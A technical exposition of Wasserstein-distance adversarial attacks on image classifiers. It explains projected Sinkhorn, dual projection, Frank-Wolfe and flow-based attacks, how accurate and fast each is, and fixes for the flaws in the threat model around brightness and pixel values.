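$$g(\alpha, \beta, \psi) = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\beta\|_2^2 - \psi\epsilon + \alpha^{\top} x + \beta^{\top} w - \sum_{i,j} e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1}\, e^{\beta_j}$$

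over all $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and over $\psi \ge 0$. Cuturi's version has neither the quadratic term in $\beta$ nor the variable $\psi$. The quadratic term is there because the target image $z$ is unknown, and $\psi$ is there because the plan has a spending limit.

### The three updates

Projected Sinkhorn maximizes $g$ by adjusting one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. It starts with every $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ set to $\log(1/n)$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, and $\psi$ set to 1.

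**Rows.** The best $\alpha$ for the current $\beta$ and $\psi$ is

$$\alpha_i = \log x_i - \log \sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1}\, e^{\beta_j}.$$

This rescales each row of the plan to sum to $x_i$, the mass of pixel $i$ in the original image. For a black pixel, $\log x_i$ is minus infinity and $e^{\alpha_i}$ is zero, so every entry in the row is zero, as required. The rescaling is the same as Cuturi's update, up to a change of variables.

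**Columns.** The mass arriving at pixel $j$ has to match the new image, $z_j = w_j - \beta_j/\lambda$. Write $S_j = \sum_i e^{\alpha_i} e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1}$. The condition is then

$$w_j - \beta_j/\lambda = e^{\beta_j} S_j .$$

The unknown $\beta_j$ appears both inside and outside an exponential, so ordinary algebra can't isolate it. The Lambert W function can. $W(s)$ is the number $t$ for which $t e^t = s$; for example, $W(e) = 1$. The solution is

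$$\beta_j = \lambda w_j - W\!\left(\lambda\, e^{\lambda w_j} S_j\right).$$

Rearranging gives $z_j$ as the Lambert W term divided by $\lambda$. That value is always positive, so the new image can't have negative pixels even when $w$ does. The Lambert W function has no elementary formula, and the implementation computes it with a root-finding routine. Wu and colleagues found that this took 26% of each iteration's running time on MNIST and 28% on CIFAR-10, using one graphics card.

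**Price.** The variable $\psi$ acts as a price on transport. A higher price shrinks the entries for long moves more than those for short ones. No formula gives its best value directly, so the algorithm takes a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of $g$ to estimate where the slope reaches zero:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - t\, \frac{\partial g/\partial \psi}{\partial^2 g/\partial \psi^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial \psi} = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\Pi_{ij} - \epsilon, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial \psi^2} = -\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2\, \Pi_{ij} .$$

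The slope is the transport cost of the current plan minus the radius of the ball. The multiplier rises if the cost exceeds the radius and falls if the cost is below it. The step factor $t$ starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it until the new multiplier is not negative.

The algorithm cycles through the three updates, then returns $w - \beta/\lambda$. Each cycle takes eight operations on an $n$ by $n$ table, compared with two for Cuturi's method. According to Wu and colleagues, the 2019 code stops when a cycle changes $g$ by no more than 0.0001 plus 0.0001 times the value of $g$.

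The two-pixel example shows how the updates work, with $\lambda = 10$ and the same $x$, $w$ and budget as before. The row update keeps 0.731 of the mass in the left pixel and moves 0.269 to the right pixel, so the row adds up to 1. The column update then changes these entries to 0.506 and 0.591. They are closer to $w$, but they add up to 1.10, which is more mass than the image has, and the plan's transport cost is now 0.591, almost twice the budget. The next update raises $\psi$ from 1 to 1.49. In the next cycle, the row update restores the total to 1, and the higher $\psi$ penalizes moving mass to the right more heavily. At the solution, $\psi$ is about 6.85, $\beta$ is (−3, 3), and the new image is (0.4 + 0.3, 0.6 − 0.3), or (0.7, 0.3).

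This is also the exact projection. The quadratic term is optimal when 0.6 of the mass moves and the entropy term when 0.5 moves, an even split, but the budget limits the move to 0.3. The entropy term therefore doesn't change the result here, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

### Inside the ball but not the nearest point

The agreement breaks down when the exact answer lies well inside the ball. Suppose there has been no gradient step, so $w = x = (1, 0)$. The exact projection leaves the image alone. The entropy term prefers to move something, and the best amount $t$ now satisfies

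$$\log\frac{1-t}{t} = 2\lambda t .$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the solution is $t = 0.106$, so the "projection" of an unchanged image moves 10.6% of its mass. With $\lambda = 1000$, it moves about 0.3%.

Both results are still within the budget of 0.3. Wong and colleagues stress that the entropy term changes the objective but not the constraints, so the regularised program can only return images from the true Wasserstein ball. Its error is that the image it returns is not the exact projection. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm has converged. After one cycle of the two-pixel example, the plan broke both the budget and the mass constraint. Hu and colleagues later added explicit checks on both constraints to the stopping rule.

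The entropy term adds a little unwanted blur, and the spreading also uses up the attacker's budget. Suppose both pixels are equally grey, with $w = x = (0.5, 0.5)$ and a budget of 0.3. The regularised plan moves 0.15 from left to right and 0.15 from right to left. This uses the whole budget, even though the image doesn't change and its Wasserstein distance from the original is zero. The same happens for every finite $\lambda$, because the swap improves the entropy and leaves the quadratic term unchanged.

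The program constrains the cost of the transport plan that the algorithm finds, which may not be the lowest-cost plan for the same image. In any flat region of an image, for example, pixels can swap equal amounts of mass, which adds to the plan's cost without changing the image. Wu and colleagues used an exact solver to measure the distance between attacked and original images for the first 100 MNIST test images. With a budget of 0.5 and $\lambda = 1000$, the distance averaged only 0.11. Such swaps probably account for much of this shortfall. Hu and colleagues also found that the 2019 attack often used less than half of its budget.

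Wu and colleagues explain the error by comparing the sizes of the two terms. When $w$ is close to $x$, the quadratic term can be almost zero, so the entropy term dominates unless its weight is tiny. For a uniformly grey image of $n$ pixels, a plan that leaves all the mass in place has an entropy sum of $-\log n$, the worst possible value for that image. Spreading the mass evenly lowers the sum to $-2\log n$. The gap grows with $n$, so larger images need a larger $\lambda$. The quadratic term matters more when $w$ is far from $x$, and they believe this is why the 2019 attack works better with large gradient steps.

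### Choosing lambda and the cost exponent

$\lambda = 1000$ is less exact on ordinary images than the 0.3% figure suggests, because that figure is for an image with all its mass in one pixel. If a pixel holds a fraction $m$ of the mass, the quadratic term for moving a given share of that pixel's mass is multiplied by $m^2$ and the entropy term by $m$, so the effective setting is $\lambda m$. A white pixel in an average MNIST digit holds about 1/102 of the mass, so $\lambda = 1000$ has roughly the same effect on it as $\lambda = 10$ has on the two-pixel image. If such a pixel has one black neighbour and the budget doesn't bind, about 11% of its mass leaks into that neighbour.

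CIFAR-10 images spread their mass over 3,072 values, so each value holds 1/3,072 of the total on average. Multiplying this by the paper's setting of $\lambda = 3000$ gives about 1. The projection is therefore not necessarily more accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though $\lambda$ is larger.

In side experiments on MNIST, Wong and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000. With small values, the images were heavily blurred and the attack needed larger budgets to succeed. At 1 and 10 the attack found no adversarial examples, and at 100 it found almost none.

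Raising $\lambda$ further slows the projection and eventually causes numerical failures. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues counted an average of 33 cycles per projection at $\lambda = 3000$ and 79 at 10,000. They encountered numerical failures at 20,000 on CIFAR-10 and at 2,000 on MNIST. The formulas contain exponentials such as $e^{\lambda w_j}$, which overflow in the single-precision arithmetic common on graphics cards once the exponent passes about 88.

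The same experiments also raised the cost exponent $p$ to as high as 5, where the transport cost of a two-pixel move is 32 times that of a one-pixel move. Higher exponents produced blockier changes, in which more pixels changed by large amounts, and partly offset the blur from a small $\lambda$, presumably because the higher transport cost keeps mass from spreading far. The budgets needed to fool the classifier also rose because the same movement had a higher transport cost, so a budget found with one exponent is little help in predicting the budget for another.

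Wong and colleagues point out that for $p = 1$, a method based on Kantorovich duality could solve the problem more efficiently. They kept the general method so that it would work with any cost matrix.

### Local transport plans

Although the formulas are short, each cycle handles tables with $n^2$ entries. Wong and colleagues reduce this number by letting mass move only within a 5 by 5 window centered on its starting pixel, so each pixel has at most 25 destinations, including itself. Mass can move up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, or 2.83 pixels along a diagonal.

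Restricting transport to a window of $k$ by $k$ pixels reduces the work per cycle from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $nk^2$. With a 5 by 5 window, an MNIST plan shrinks from 614,656 entries to at most 19,600, and the plan for one CIFAR-10 colour channel shrinks from 1,048,576 to at most 25,600. The transport costs are the same around every pixel, so a single table of 25 numbers, shared by all colour channels, replaces the whole cost matrix. The algorithm can apply this table with the fast routines that neural networks use for convolutional filters.

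On CIFAR-10, projecting a batch of 100 images on a single Titan X graphics card typically took 30 to 40 cycles of about 0.02 seconds each, or 0.6 to 0.8 seconds in total. If every image needed all 400 iterations of the attack, the projections for the 10,000-image test set would take about seven to nine hours. This is practical for research, but projection still takes far more computation than the clipping in an L-infinity attack.

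A local plan is an ordinary transport plan with zero entries outside the window. Any image it produces is therefore inside the full Wasserstein ball, so the restriction can weaken the attack but not strengthen it. Repeated PGD steps can't move mass beyond the window, because each projection starts from the original image. As Hu and colleagues note, a 5 by 5 window rules out shifting an image by more than two pixels, however large the budget.

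Wong and colleagues attacked a standard MNIST model and one with proven L-infinity robustness, using windows of several sizes. A 3 by 3 window was too small for the robust model, which still classified 41% of the digits correctly at a budget of 1.83. Larger windows all performed about equally well. The 3 by 3 window failed at least partly because mass can travel at most √2 pixels within it. No transport plan can therefore cost more than 1.41, and raising the budget above that has no effect. For a 5 by 5 window the limit is 2.83, which is above every budget in the paper's MNIST tests.

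The comparison doesn't show that a 5 by 5 window is as good as a larger one, because all the windows used the same approximate projection at $\lambda = 1000$. A larger window also gives the entropy term more places to spread mass. A more accurate projection might benefit more from a larger window.

### Settings and the growing budget

The main experiments used these settings:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
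|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Window | 5 by 5 | 5 by 5 |
| Step size | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First test budget | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Growth factor of the test budget | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| Most test iterations | 200 | 400 |
| Budgets in adversarial training | 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| Most training iterations | 50 | 50 |

Wong and colleagues increase the budget during a single attack instead of running a separate attack for each budget. On MNIST, they start with a budget of 0.3 and multiply it by 1.1 every ten iterations, stopping as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. They give the largest possible budget as 2, which is about what twenty increases produce. But the twentieth increase comes at the end of the 200 iterations, so the largest budget the attack can use is 0.3 × 1.1¹⁹, or 1.83. On CIFAR-10, forty increases take the budget from 0.001 to 0.53.

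One run thus records the budget at which the attack first fooled each image. Adversarial accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is the share of images the attack had not fooled by the time its budget reached 0.5. Using one run for all budgets saves a great deal of computation, but the attack has run the fewest iterations when the budget is small. On MNIST, it runs only ten iterations at 0.3, but has run 130 on any digit it still has not fooled when the budget passes 1. High accuracy at small budgets may therefore partly reflect a short search.

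Adversarial training uses a version of the same schedule that takes less compute. The budget grows by a factor of 1.4 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10 every five iterations, and the network trains on the first adversarial example that the attack finds. In the training of Mądry's group, by contrast, the attack keeps raising the loss within a fixed ball. An attack that stops at the first wrong label tends to produce images just past the classifier's decision boundary, so the network trains on few of the highest-loss images that a given budget allows.

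## More exact projections and stronger attacks

In 2020, two groups independently made the Wasserstein attack much stronger. Wu and colleagues replaced the approximate projection, while Hu and colleagues kept a version of it and changed the gradient step before it. In 2021, Wegel and colleagues ran the whole attack on flows instead of images, mainly to make it faster.

### Measuring the projection error

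Wu's group first tested projected Sinkhorn without a classifier. They drew two lists of 400 random numbers, scaled each to sum to 1, and treated them as 20 by 20 images, $a$ and $b$. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.797. They then projected $b$ onto balls around $a$ and used an exact solver to measure how far each result was from $a$.

With a radius of 0.5, $b$ lies outside the ball, so the nearest allowed image is on the edge, 0.5 from the centre. With a radius of 1.0, $b$ is inside the ball, so the projection should return $b$ itself, which is 0.797 from the centre. The table lists the projected Sinkhorn results from the strongest regularisation to the weakest.

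| Radius | Correct distance | Projected Sinkhorn | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.267, 0.402, 0.437 | 28, 44, 205 |
| 1.0 | 0.797 | 0.356, 0.498, 0.555 | 21, 111, 197 |

Weaker regularisation reduced the error but took up to nine times as many cycles, and every result was still too close to $a$. A fourth setting, equivalent to $\lambda = 20{,}000$, failed numerically. Both methods from Wu's group gave 0.500 and 0.797 after many iterations on the same problem.

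The second row of the table shows why the 2019 attack needs large steps. After a few iterations of PGD, the attacked image is usually still inside the ball, and an exact projection would leave it unchanged. Projected Sinkhorn instead computes a new transport plan from the original image each time, and the entropy term favours even exchanges of mass between neighbouring pixels over one-way movement. The attacked image differs from the original only through one-way movement, so each projection undoes some of the attack's progress.

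Suppose each projection keeps roughly 70% of the distance from the original, as in the best result for the larger ball (0.555 out of 0.797). If each gradient step adds a distance $s$, the attack levels off at $0.7s/0.3$, or about $2.3s$, however long it runs. The percentage kept isn't actually fixed, but experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are consistent with this estimate. PGD with projected Sinkhorn hardly reduced accuracy at step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01. Steps of 0.1 and 1.0 reduced it, but erratically, and the loss stayed well below what the new attacks reached.

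### Optimising the transport plan

Both of the new methods search over transport plans instead of images. Checking whether an image is within the budget takes a linear program, but an attack that keeps track of the plan can simply multiply each entry by its distance and add up the results. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0}\ L(\Pi^{\top}\mathbf{1},\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \le \delta,$$

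where $\Pi^{\top}\mathbf{1}$ is the image the plan produces, found by adding up each column. Here $x$ holds ordinary pixel values, and $\delta$ is the budget $\epsilon$ times the image's total mass. The attacker no longer needs a separate constraint on the new image, because every plan produces one.

The gradient is also easy to compute. The new formulation in effect adds a fixed linear layer in front of the network, so one ordinary backward pass gives the gradient for the whole plan. If $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the brightness of pixel $j$, then the derivative with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ is also $g_j$, whichever pixel $i$ the mass comes from.

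The plan still has far more entries than the image, so Wu's group keeps the 5 by 5 window from the 2019 attack.

### Dual projection

The first method is PGD on the plan. A gradient step turns the current plan into a table $G$, which usually breaks the constraints, and the projection finds the nearest valid plan:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij}=x_i, \quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta .$$

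The projection finds the nearest plan, measured by its entries, which may not produce the nearest image. The argument for the method still holds because the attack now searches over plans.

Wu's group first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between projecting onto the row constraints and onto the limit on transport cost. It converged slowly, even on a 100-pixel test. They then moved the cost limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\psi$, as projected Sinkhorn does. For a fixed $\psi$, completing the square shows that the best plan is the one nearest to $G - \psi C$ that satisfies the row constraints. Each of these constraints involves only one row, so the problem splits into one small projection per pixel.

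Each small projection has to find the nearest list of non-negative numbers with a given total. The set of such lists is called a simplex. The solution subtracts the same number from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \max(G_{ij} - \psi C_{ij} - \tau_i,\ 0),$$

with $\tau_i$ chosen so that the row adds up to $x_i$. For example, to project (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) onto the lists with a total of 1, subtract 0.15 to get (0.65, 0.35, 0). Sorting the entries is enough to find the right number to subtract.

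The only remaining unknown is the Lagrange multiplier on the transport cost. Raising the multiplier never increases the plan's transport cost, so the method finds it by bisection. At each step, it computes the plan for the midpoint of an interval known to contain the right multiplier. If the plan's transport cost exceeds $\delta$, the midpoint is too low and becomes the new lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end.

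The lower end starts at zero. For the upper end, Wu's group proves that the right price is at most

$$\frac{2\max|G_{ij}| + \max x_i}{\min_{i\ne j} C_{ij}} .$$

When the multiplier is above this bound, every pixel keeps all of its mass. The bound's denominator is the distance between adjacent pixels, which is 1, and the attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the bound is usually between 2 and 3. Fifteen halvings shrink an interval of length 3 to below the stopping tolerance of 0.0001. Wu's group recommends the upper end of the final interval because the transport plan there stays within the budget.

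In the two-pixel example, all the mass starts in the left pixel and the budget is 0.3. Suppose a gradient step changes the first row of the plan from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6). For a given $\psi$, the projected row is $(0.4 + \psi/2,\ 0.6 - \psi/2)$ as long as both entries are non-negative. The bound gives a starting interval from 0 to 2.2. The first midpoint, 1.1, moves only 0.05 of the mass, so $\psi$ is too high. The next, 0.55, moves 0.325, which is slightly over the budget. The bisection converges to 0.6, where the row is (0.7, 0.3). Without a gradient step, it converges to $\psi = 0$ and leaves the row at (1, 0), whereas projected Sinkhorn with $\lambda = 10$ moves 10.6% of the mass.

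### Frank-Wolfe with a regularised linear step

The second method avoids projection altogether. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, from 1956, replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the current plan, finds the valid plan $\hat\Pi$ that is best for that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$\Pi^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)} + \eta_t \hat\Pi, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{t+1}.$$

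The set of valid plans is convex, so a weighted average of two valid plans is valid too. The step sizes are 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and need no tuning.

The method finds $\hat\Pi$ by minimising $\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}H_{ij}$ under the usual constraints, where $H$ is the negative of the gradient. For a fixed weight $\psi$ on the transport cost, all of each pixel's mass should go to the destination with the lowest $H_{ij} + \psi C_{ij}$. The difficulty is that this rule never splits a pixel's mass between destinations.

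Wu's group shows the problem with a two-pixel image. Suppose the first row of $H$ is (1, −1), so moving mass to the right raises the loss. With the budget of 0.3, the best plan moves 0.3. But the rule moves all the mass if the transport penalty is below 2 and none if it is above 2. At exactly 2, the destinations tie, so the rule doesn't determine how much to move. A tiny rounding error can then send all the mass to the right, using more than three times the budget.

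Adding an entropy term with a small weight $\gamma$ replaces the minimum in each row with a smooth version, called a softmin:

$$\hat\Pi_{ij} = x_i\, \frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}} .$$

Each pixel now divides its mass among the destinations, with almost all of it going to the best one unless there is a near tie. With $\gamma = 0.001$, a multiplier of 2.00085 moves exactly 0.3 of the mass in the example. Bisection finds the multiplier, as in dual projection. The researchers also tried Newton's method, which projected Sinkhorn uses to find its own multiplier, but it sometimes failed to converge because the function still has nearly sharp corners.

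The entropy term causes much less error here than in projected Sinkhorn, because it is weighed against a gradient whose largest entry is always scaled to 1, rather than a squared distance that can be close to zero. The error also shrinks exponentially as $\gamma$ decreases, according to earlier work on linear programs. A small $\gamma$ doesn't slow the bisection.

### Exactness and speed

| | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank-Wolfe step |
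|---|---|---|---|
| Searches over | Images | Transport plans | Transport plans |
| Solves its own subproblem exactly | No | Yes | No |
| Work per cycle, $k$ by $k$ window | $nk^2$ | $nk^2\log k$ | $nk^2$ |
| Convergence | Rate unknown | Error halves each cycle | Error halves each cycle |
| Cycles on MNIST | 80 to 92 | 15 | 15 |
| Cycles on CIFAR-10 | 33 | 15 | 15 |

The projected Sinkhorn figures use the regularisation from 2019. The "no" for the Frank-Wolfe step comes from *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, 2020), a master's thesis that extends the group's paper. "Exactly" means within the bisection's tolerance.

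Each cycle of the new methods is also faster. On a P100 graphics card, a cycle of dual projection was 5 to 7 times as fast as a cycle of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. A Frank-Wolfe cycle was 2 to 3 times as fast as a dual projection cycle. Given the cycle counts and times for MNIST, one projected Sinkhorn projection takes roughly 27 to 43 times as long as one dual projection.

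These ratios depend on the hardware. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a projected Sinkhorn cycle on ImageNet was slightly faster than a dual projection cycle but took at least twice as long as a Frank-Wolfe cycle. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Lambert W function slows projected Sinkhorn down. This can't be the whole explanation, because the function takes only about a quarter of each MNIST cycle, and removing it would make a cycle about 1.35 times as fast.

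The more accurate methods also use more of the budget. With a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, dual projection averaged a distance of 0.493 and Frank-Wolfe 0.428, before a correction for pixels brighter than white, while projected Sinkhorn averaged only 0.11 on the same images. Dual projection was usually slightly better than Frank-Wolfe at fooling classifiers, though it needed a well-chosen step size. Both were far better than projected Sinkhorn. At a budget of 0.5, projected Sinkhorn left a standard MNIST model with 40.1% accuracy, while the new attacks reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

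Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball. PGD with dual projection would reach the global maximum if the loss were concave in the pixel values, but for real networks it is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient gives no allowed direction of improvement.

### A larger step along the gradient

Wu's group changed the gradient step as well as the projection, so their classifier results don't show how much of the improvement comes from a better projection. They used the sign of the gradient with projected Sinkhorn, as in 2019, and the gradient divided by its largest entry with dual projection. The test on random images isolates the projection error. Hu and colleagues' experiments show that the choice of step also matters a great deal.

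Hu's group kept projected Sinkhorn, with an added constraint on pixel values, and changed the step in two ways, first by making it larger. In the 2019 attack, a step changes each pixel value by 0.1, about 0.1% of the mass of an average MNIST digit. Hu's group scaled the step to the image's mass and let a single pixel change by up to 6% of that mass, about 60 times as much. If projected Sinkhorn pulls small steps back towards the original image, a larger step should help even with no change to the projection.

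The second change was to the step direction. A sign step changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that barely affect the loss. The new step follows the L2-normalised gradient, rescaled so that the pixel with the steepest gradient still changes by 0.06 and the others change in proportion. Hu and colleagues chose this direction because sign steps were known to give weaker attacks under norm limits. It may also suit the Wasserstein ball better, because any movement of mass uses up the budget, and a sign step can lead the projection to use some of it on pixels that hardly matter.

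To separate the two effects, Hu's group attacked the MNIST model that Wong's group had adversarially trained. Each entry is the percentage of digits the model still classified correctly.

| Attack | Budget 0.128 | Budget 0.255 | Budget 0.638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack | 94 | 91 | 83 |
| With larger steps | 88 | 69 | 12 |
| With larger steps along the gradient | 39 | 8 | 1 |

The direction accounts for most of the improvement at the smallest of these budgets, while the step size alone accounts for nearly all of it at the largest.

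On a standard MNIST model, the attack by Hu's group needed an average budget of 0.135 to fool the classifier, compared with 0.443 for the 2019 attack. It took 38 minutes to run over the test set, while the 2019 attack took 34. The extra pixel constraint would have raised the time to 78 minutes, but Hu's group starts each projection from the previous one's final dual variables for the row, column and transport-budget constraints.

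Larger steps strengthen the attack only up to a point. Against the group's own adversarially trained MNIST model, increasing the step from 0.02 to 0.06 lowered accuracy from 49% to 41% at a budget of 0.51. Increasing it to 0.08 didn't change accuracy but lengthened the run from 2.5 to 3 hours, and steps above 0.08 caused numerical problems. For small budgets, the attack limits the step to half the budget, because a larger step slows the projection without making the attack stronger.

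### Gradient descent on flows

Wegel and colleagues run PGD on the flows between adjacent pixels, where the Wasserstein limit becomes an L1 limit. This involves far fewer values than even a local transport plan, and mass can travel any distance by moving from one pixel to the next, so the attack doesn't need to limit transport to a local window.

Moving a little mass from a pixel to its right-hand neighbour darkens the first and brightens the second, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that flow is $g_{i,j+1} - g_{i,j}$, the difference between the two pixels' gradients. A gradient step on flows conserves mass automatically, unlike a step on pixel values.

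After each step, the flows can exceed the budget or leave a pixel with negative mass. When they do, the attack still has to project them onto the nearest flows, in L1 distance, that are within both limits. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The attack stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image. The resulting image is always within the budget, because its Wasserstein distance from the original can't exceed the total flow between them.

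In their first experiments, Wegel and colleagues found that the flow attack was about 160 times faster per image than the 2019 attack, but produced perturbations about 1.2 times larger. They used normalised greyscale images and city-block distances, and limited both attacks to 30 iterations. The 2019 tests allowed up to 200 on MNIST, so the lower limit may have kept the older attack from finding its best perturbations. Wegel and colleagues say they did not evaluate their attack thoroughly, and they did not compare it with the two from 2020. The flow attack is promising where speed matters, but there is no evidence that it is the strongest choice for testing a model.

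### Later comparisons and attacks

The 2020 attacks still appear to be the strongest published ones for this threat model. In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) ran Frank-Wolfe and Hu and colleagues' attack with their default settings on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Frank-Wolfe fooled the network much more often at the same nominal budget, but it took an average of 902 seconds per batch of 64 images. Hu and colleagues' attack averaged 329 seconds and got faster as the budget grew. An attack with fast iterations can still be slow overall, because the total time also depends on how many iterations it runs and when it stops.

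The difference in success rates is harder to interpret, because Hu's group scales each colour channel separately, while Wu's group scales by the mass of the whole image. For an image with equal mass in each channel, the same movement counts for three times as much under Hu's definition. To fool the network about 99% of the time, Bezirganyan used a budget of 0.0335 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.321 for Hu's attack. If the programs follow the published definitions, the budget for Hu's attack is about three times as large when both are measured on the same scale, rather than almost ten times.

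Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, reports an attack that broke the MNIST test set in 3.2 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for Hu and colleagues' method. It replaces the strict mass constraints with penalties, so an image can gain or lose brightness. Subramanyam acknowledges that the distances aren't comparable with those in the earlier work. Because the attack can make changes that the other attacks can't, its speed doesn't show that it is better at searching the same Wasserstein ball.

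Other recent attacks use the Wasserstein distance for different problems. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies Wasserstein PGD to time series instead of images. The W-PGD attack in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) is a distributional attack, in which all the images in a dataset share one perturbation budget. After each gradient step, it scales all their perturbations by a common factor to fit that budget.

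## Keeping brightness and pixel values valid

A Wasserstein attack should only move brightness between pixels and should produce an image that a screen can display. The 2019 definition of the threat model guarantees neither. It compares normalised images, so an attacker can dim an image without increasing the measured distance. An attacker can also move so much brightness onto one pixel that its value exceeds the valid maximum. Hu and colleagues identified and fixed both flaws.

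### Dimming an image at no cost

If an attacker divides every pixel of a digit by 30, the pixel total also falls by a factor of 30, so the dimmed image and the original are identical after normalising. The Wasserstein distance between them is therefore zero, which puts the dimmed image inside every Wasserstein ball around the original. When Hu's group dimmed the MNIST test set in this way, the model that Wong's group had adversarially trained misclassified 86% of it, compared with the 90% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

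The attack needs no gradient or search, but it dims a white pixel from 1 to 0.033, which is close to the largest possible L-infinity change, and a person would struggle to see the digit on a screen. It is more a counterexample to the definition than a practical attack. The network probably fails because its layers add constants, called biases, to their weighted sums. The biases stay the same size when the input shrinks, so they largely determine the label of a very dim image.

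The repair is to require equal total mass. Hu and colleagues define the allowed set as

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon) = \Big\{x' : W(x,x') \le \epsilon,\ \ \textstyle\sum_i x'_i = \sum_i x_i,\ \ 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \Big\}.$$

For greyscale images, a distance of zero now means that the two images are identical, as a true distance requires. This still isn't true for colour images, because the written definition fixes the total mass over all three channels but normalises each channel separately. An attacker could dim the red channel and brighten the green one by the same amount, and the distance would be zero. The attack algorithms don't do this, because their transport plans keep mass within each channel.

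The 2019 algorithm already followed the equal-mass rule implicitly, since it multiplies the projected image by the original's total mass. The accuracies Wong's group measured therefore don't depend on the dimming loophole. But the group's adversarial training also never included strongly dimmed images, which may be one reason the model handled them so badly.

### Why clipping fails

Under L-infinity and L2 limits, PGD clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. The original pixels are already in that range, so clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.9 and the attack raises it to 1.1, clipping reduces the change from 0.2 to 0.1. Since no pixel's change grows, the perturbation's L-infinity and L2 norms can't grow either, and it stays within the limit.

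In a Wasserstein attack, clipping a pixel to the maximum value removes brightness that the attack moved there from other pixels. The clipped image has less total brightness, or mass, than the original, so no transport plan connects the two and, as Wu and colleagues note, the distance between them is undefined. Dividing each image by its own total makes the distance defined again, but it can be far above the perturbation budget.

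For example, a row of ten pixels might have white pixels, with value 1, in the first, second and tenth positions and black pixels elsewhere. Moving all of the first pixel's mass into the second gives a Wasserstein distance of 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 and raises the second pixel's value to 2. Clipping reduces that value to 1, so the second and tenth pixels each hold half of the mass after normalisation. The distance from the original row now also includes moving a sixth of the mass eight pixels to the right. This brings it to 0.33 + 8/6 = 1.67, five times the distance before clipping.

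Hu's group found that when stronger attacks used the original projection followed by clipping, the resulting images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and sometimes by more than 200%. An attack with a nominal budget of 0.2 could therefore produce an image more than 0.6 from the original. The 2019 attack rarely exceeded its budget, but only because it used a small part of it.

The lower limit causes less trouble, because neither projected Sinkhorn nor a search over transport plans can produce a negative pixel. The flow method of Wegel and colleagues enforces the lower limit but not the upper one. Leaving out the upper limit is safe in a proof of robustness, because the proof then covers some impossible images as well as the possible ones. At worst, this makes the guaranteed radius smaller than necessary. In an attack, leaving out the upper limit can produce an "adversarial example" that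 isn't a valid image.

### An upper limit inside the Sinkhorn iteration

Hu and colleagues keep projected Sinkhorn but add an upper limit on each pixel of the new image:

$$z_j \le r, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sum_i x_i},$$

where the sum is over the original's ordinary pixel values. On the normalised scale, $r$ is the value of a white pixel, or about 1/102 for an average MNIST digit. The paper prints the total of the stepped image in the denominator, but the attack later multiplies by the original's total, so the limit has to use the original's total too.

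The new constraint brings one more multiplier per pixel, $\phi_j \ge 0$, which is zero unless the pixel is at its limit. Setting the derivative with respect to $z_j$ to zero now gives

$$z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j + \phi_j}{\lambda}.$$

The updates for the rows and for $\psi$ stay the same, but the column update has two cases. As before, $S_j = \sum_i e^{\alpha_i} e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$, so the mass arriving at pixel $j$ is $e^{\beta_j} S_j$.

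First, the algorithm supposes that the pixel is full. The arriving mass must then equal $r$, which gives

$$\beta_j = \log r - \log S_j, \qquad \phi_j = \lambda(w_j - r) - \beta_j .$$

If this $\phi_j$ is negative, the assumption was wrong and the pixel has not reached its limit. The algorithm then sets $\phi_j$ to zero and uses the 2019 formula for $\beta_j$, with its Lambert W function. Either way, it finds the best $\beta_j$ and $\phi_j$ together, without alternating between them.

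The projection returns an image that already satisfies both limits, so the result needs no clipping. In the ten-pixel row, the second pixel is already at its maximum value, so the attack can no longer empty the first pixel into it at a Wasserstein distance of 0.33. The nearest pixel with room is two pixels away, which doubles the Wasserstein distance to 0.67.

On real digits, the pixel-value limit only slightly raised the average budget that the 2019 attack, with its original gradient step, needed to fool a standard MNIST model, from 0.443 to 0.460. Clipping had apparently given that attack only a small unfair advantage.

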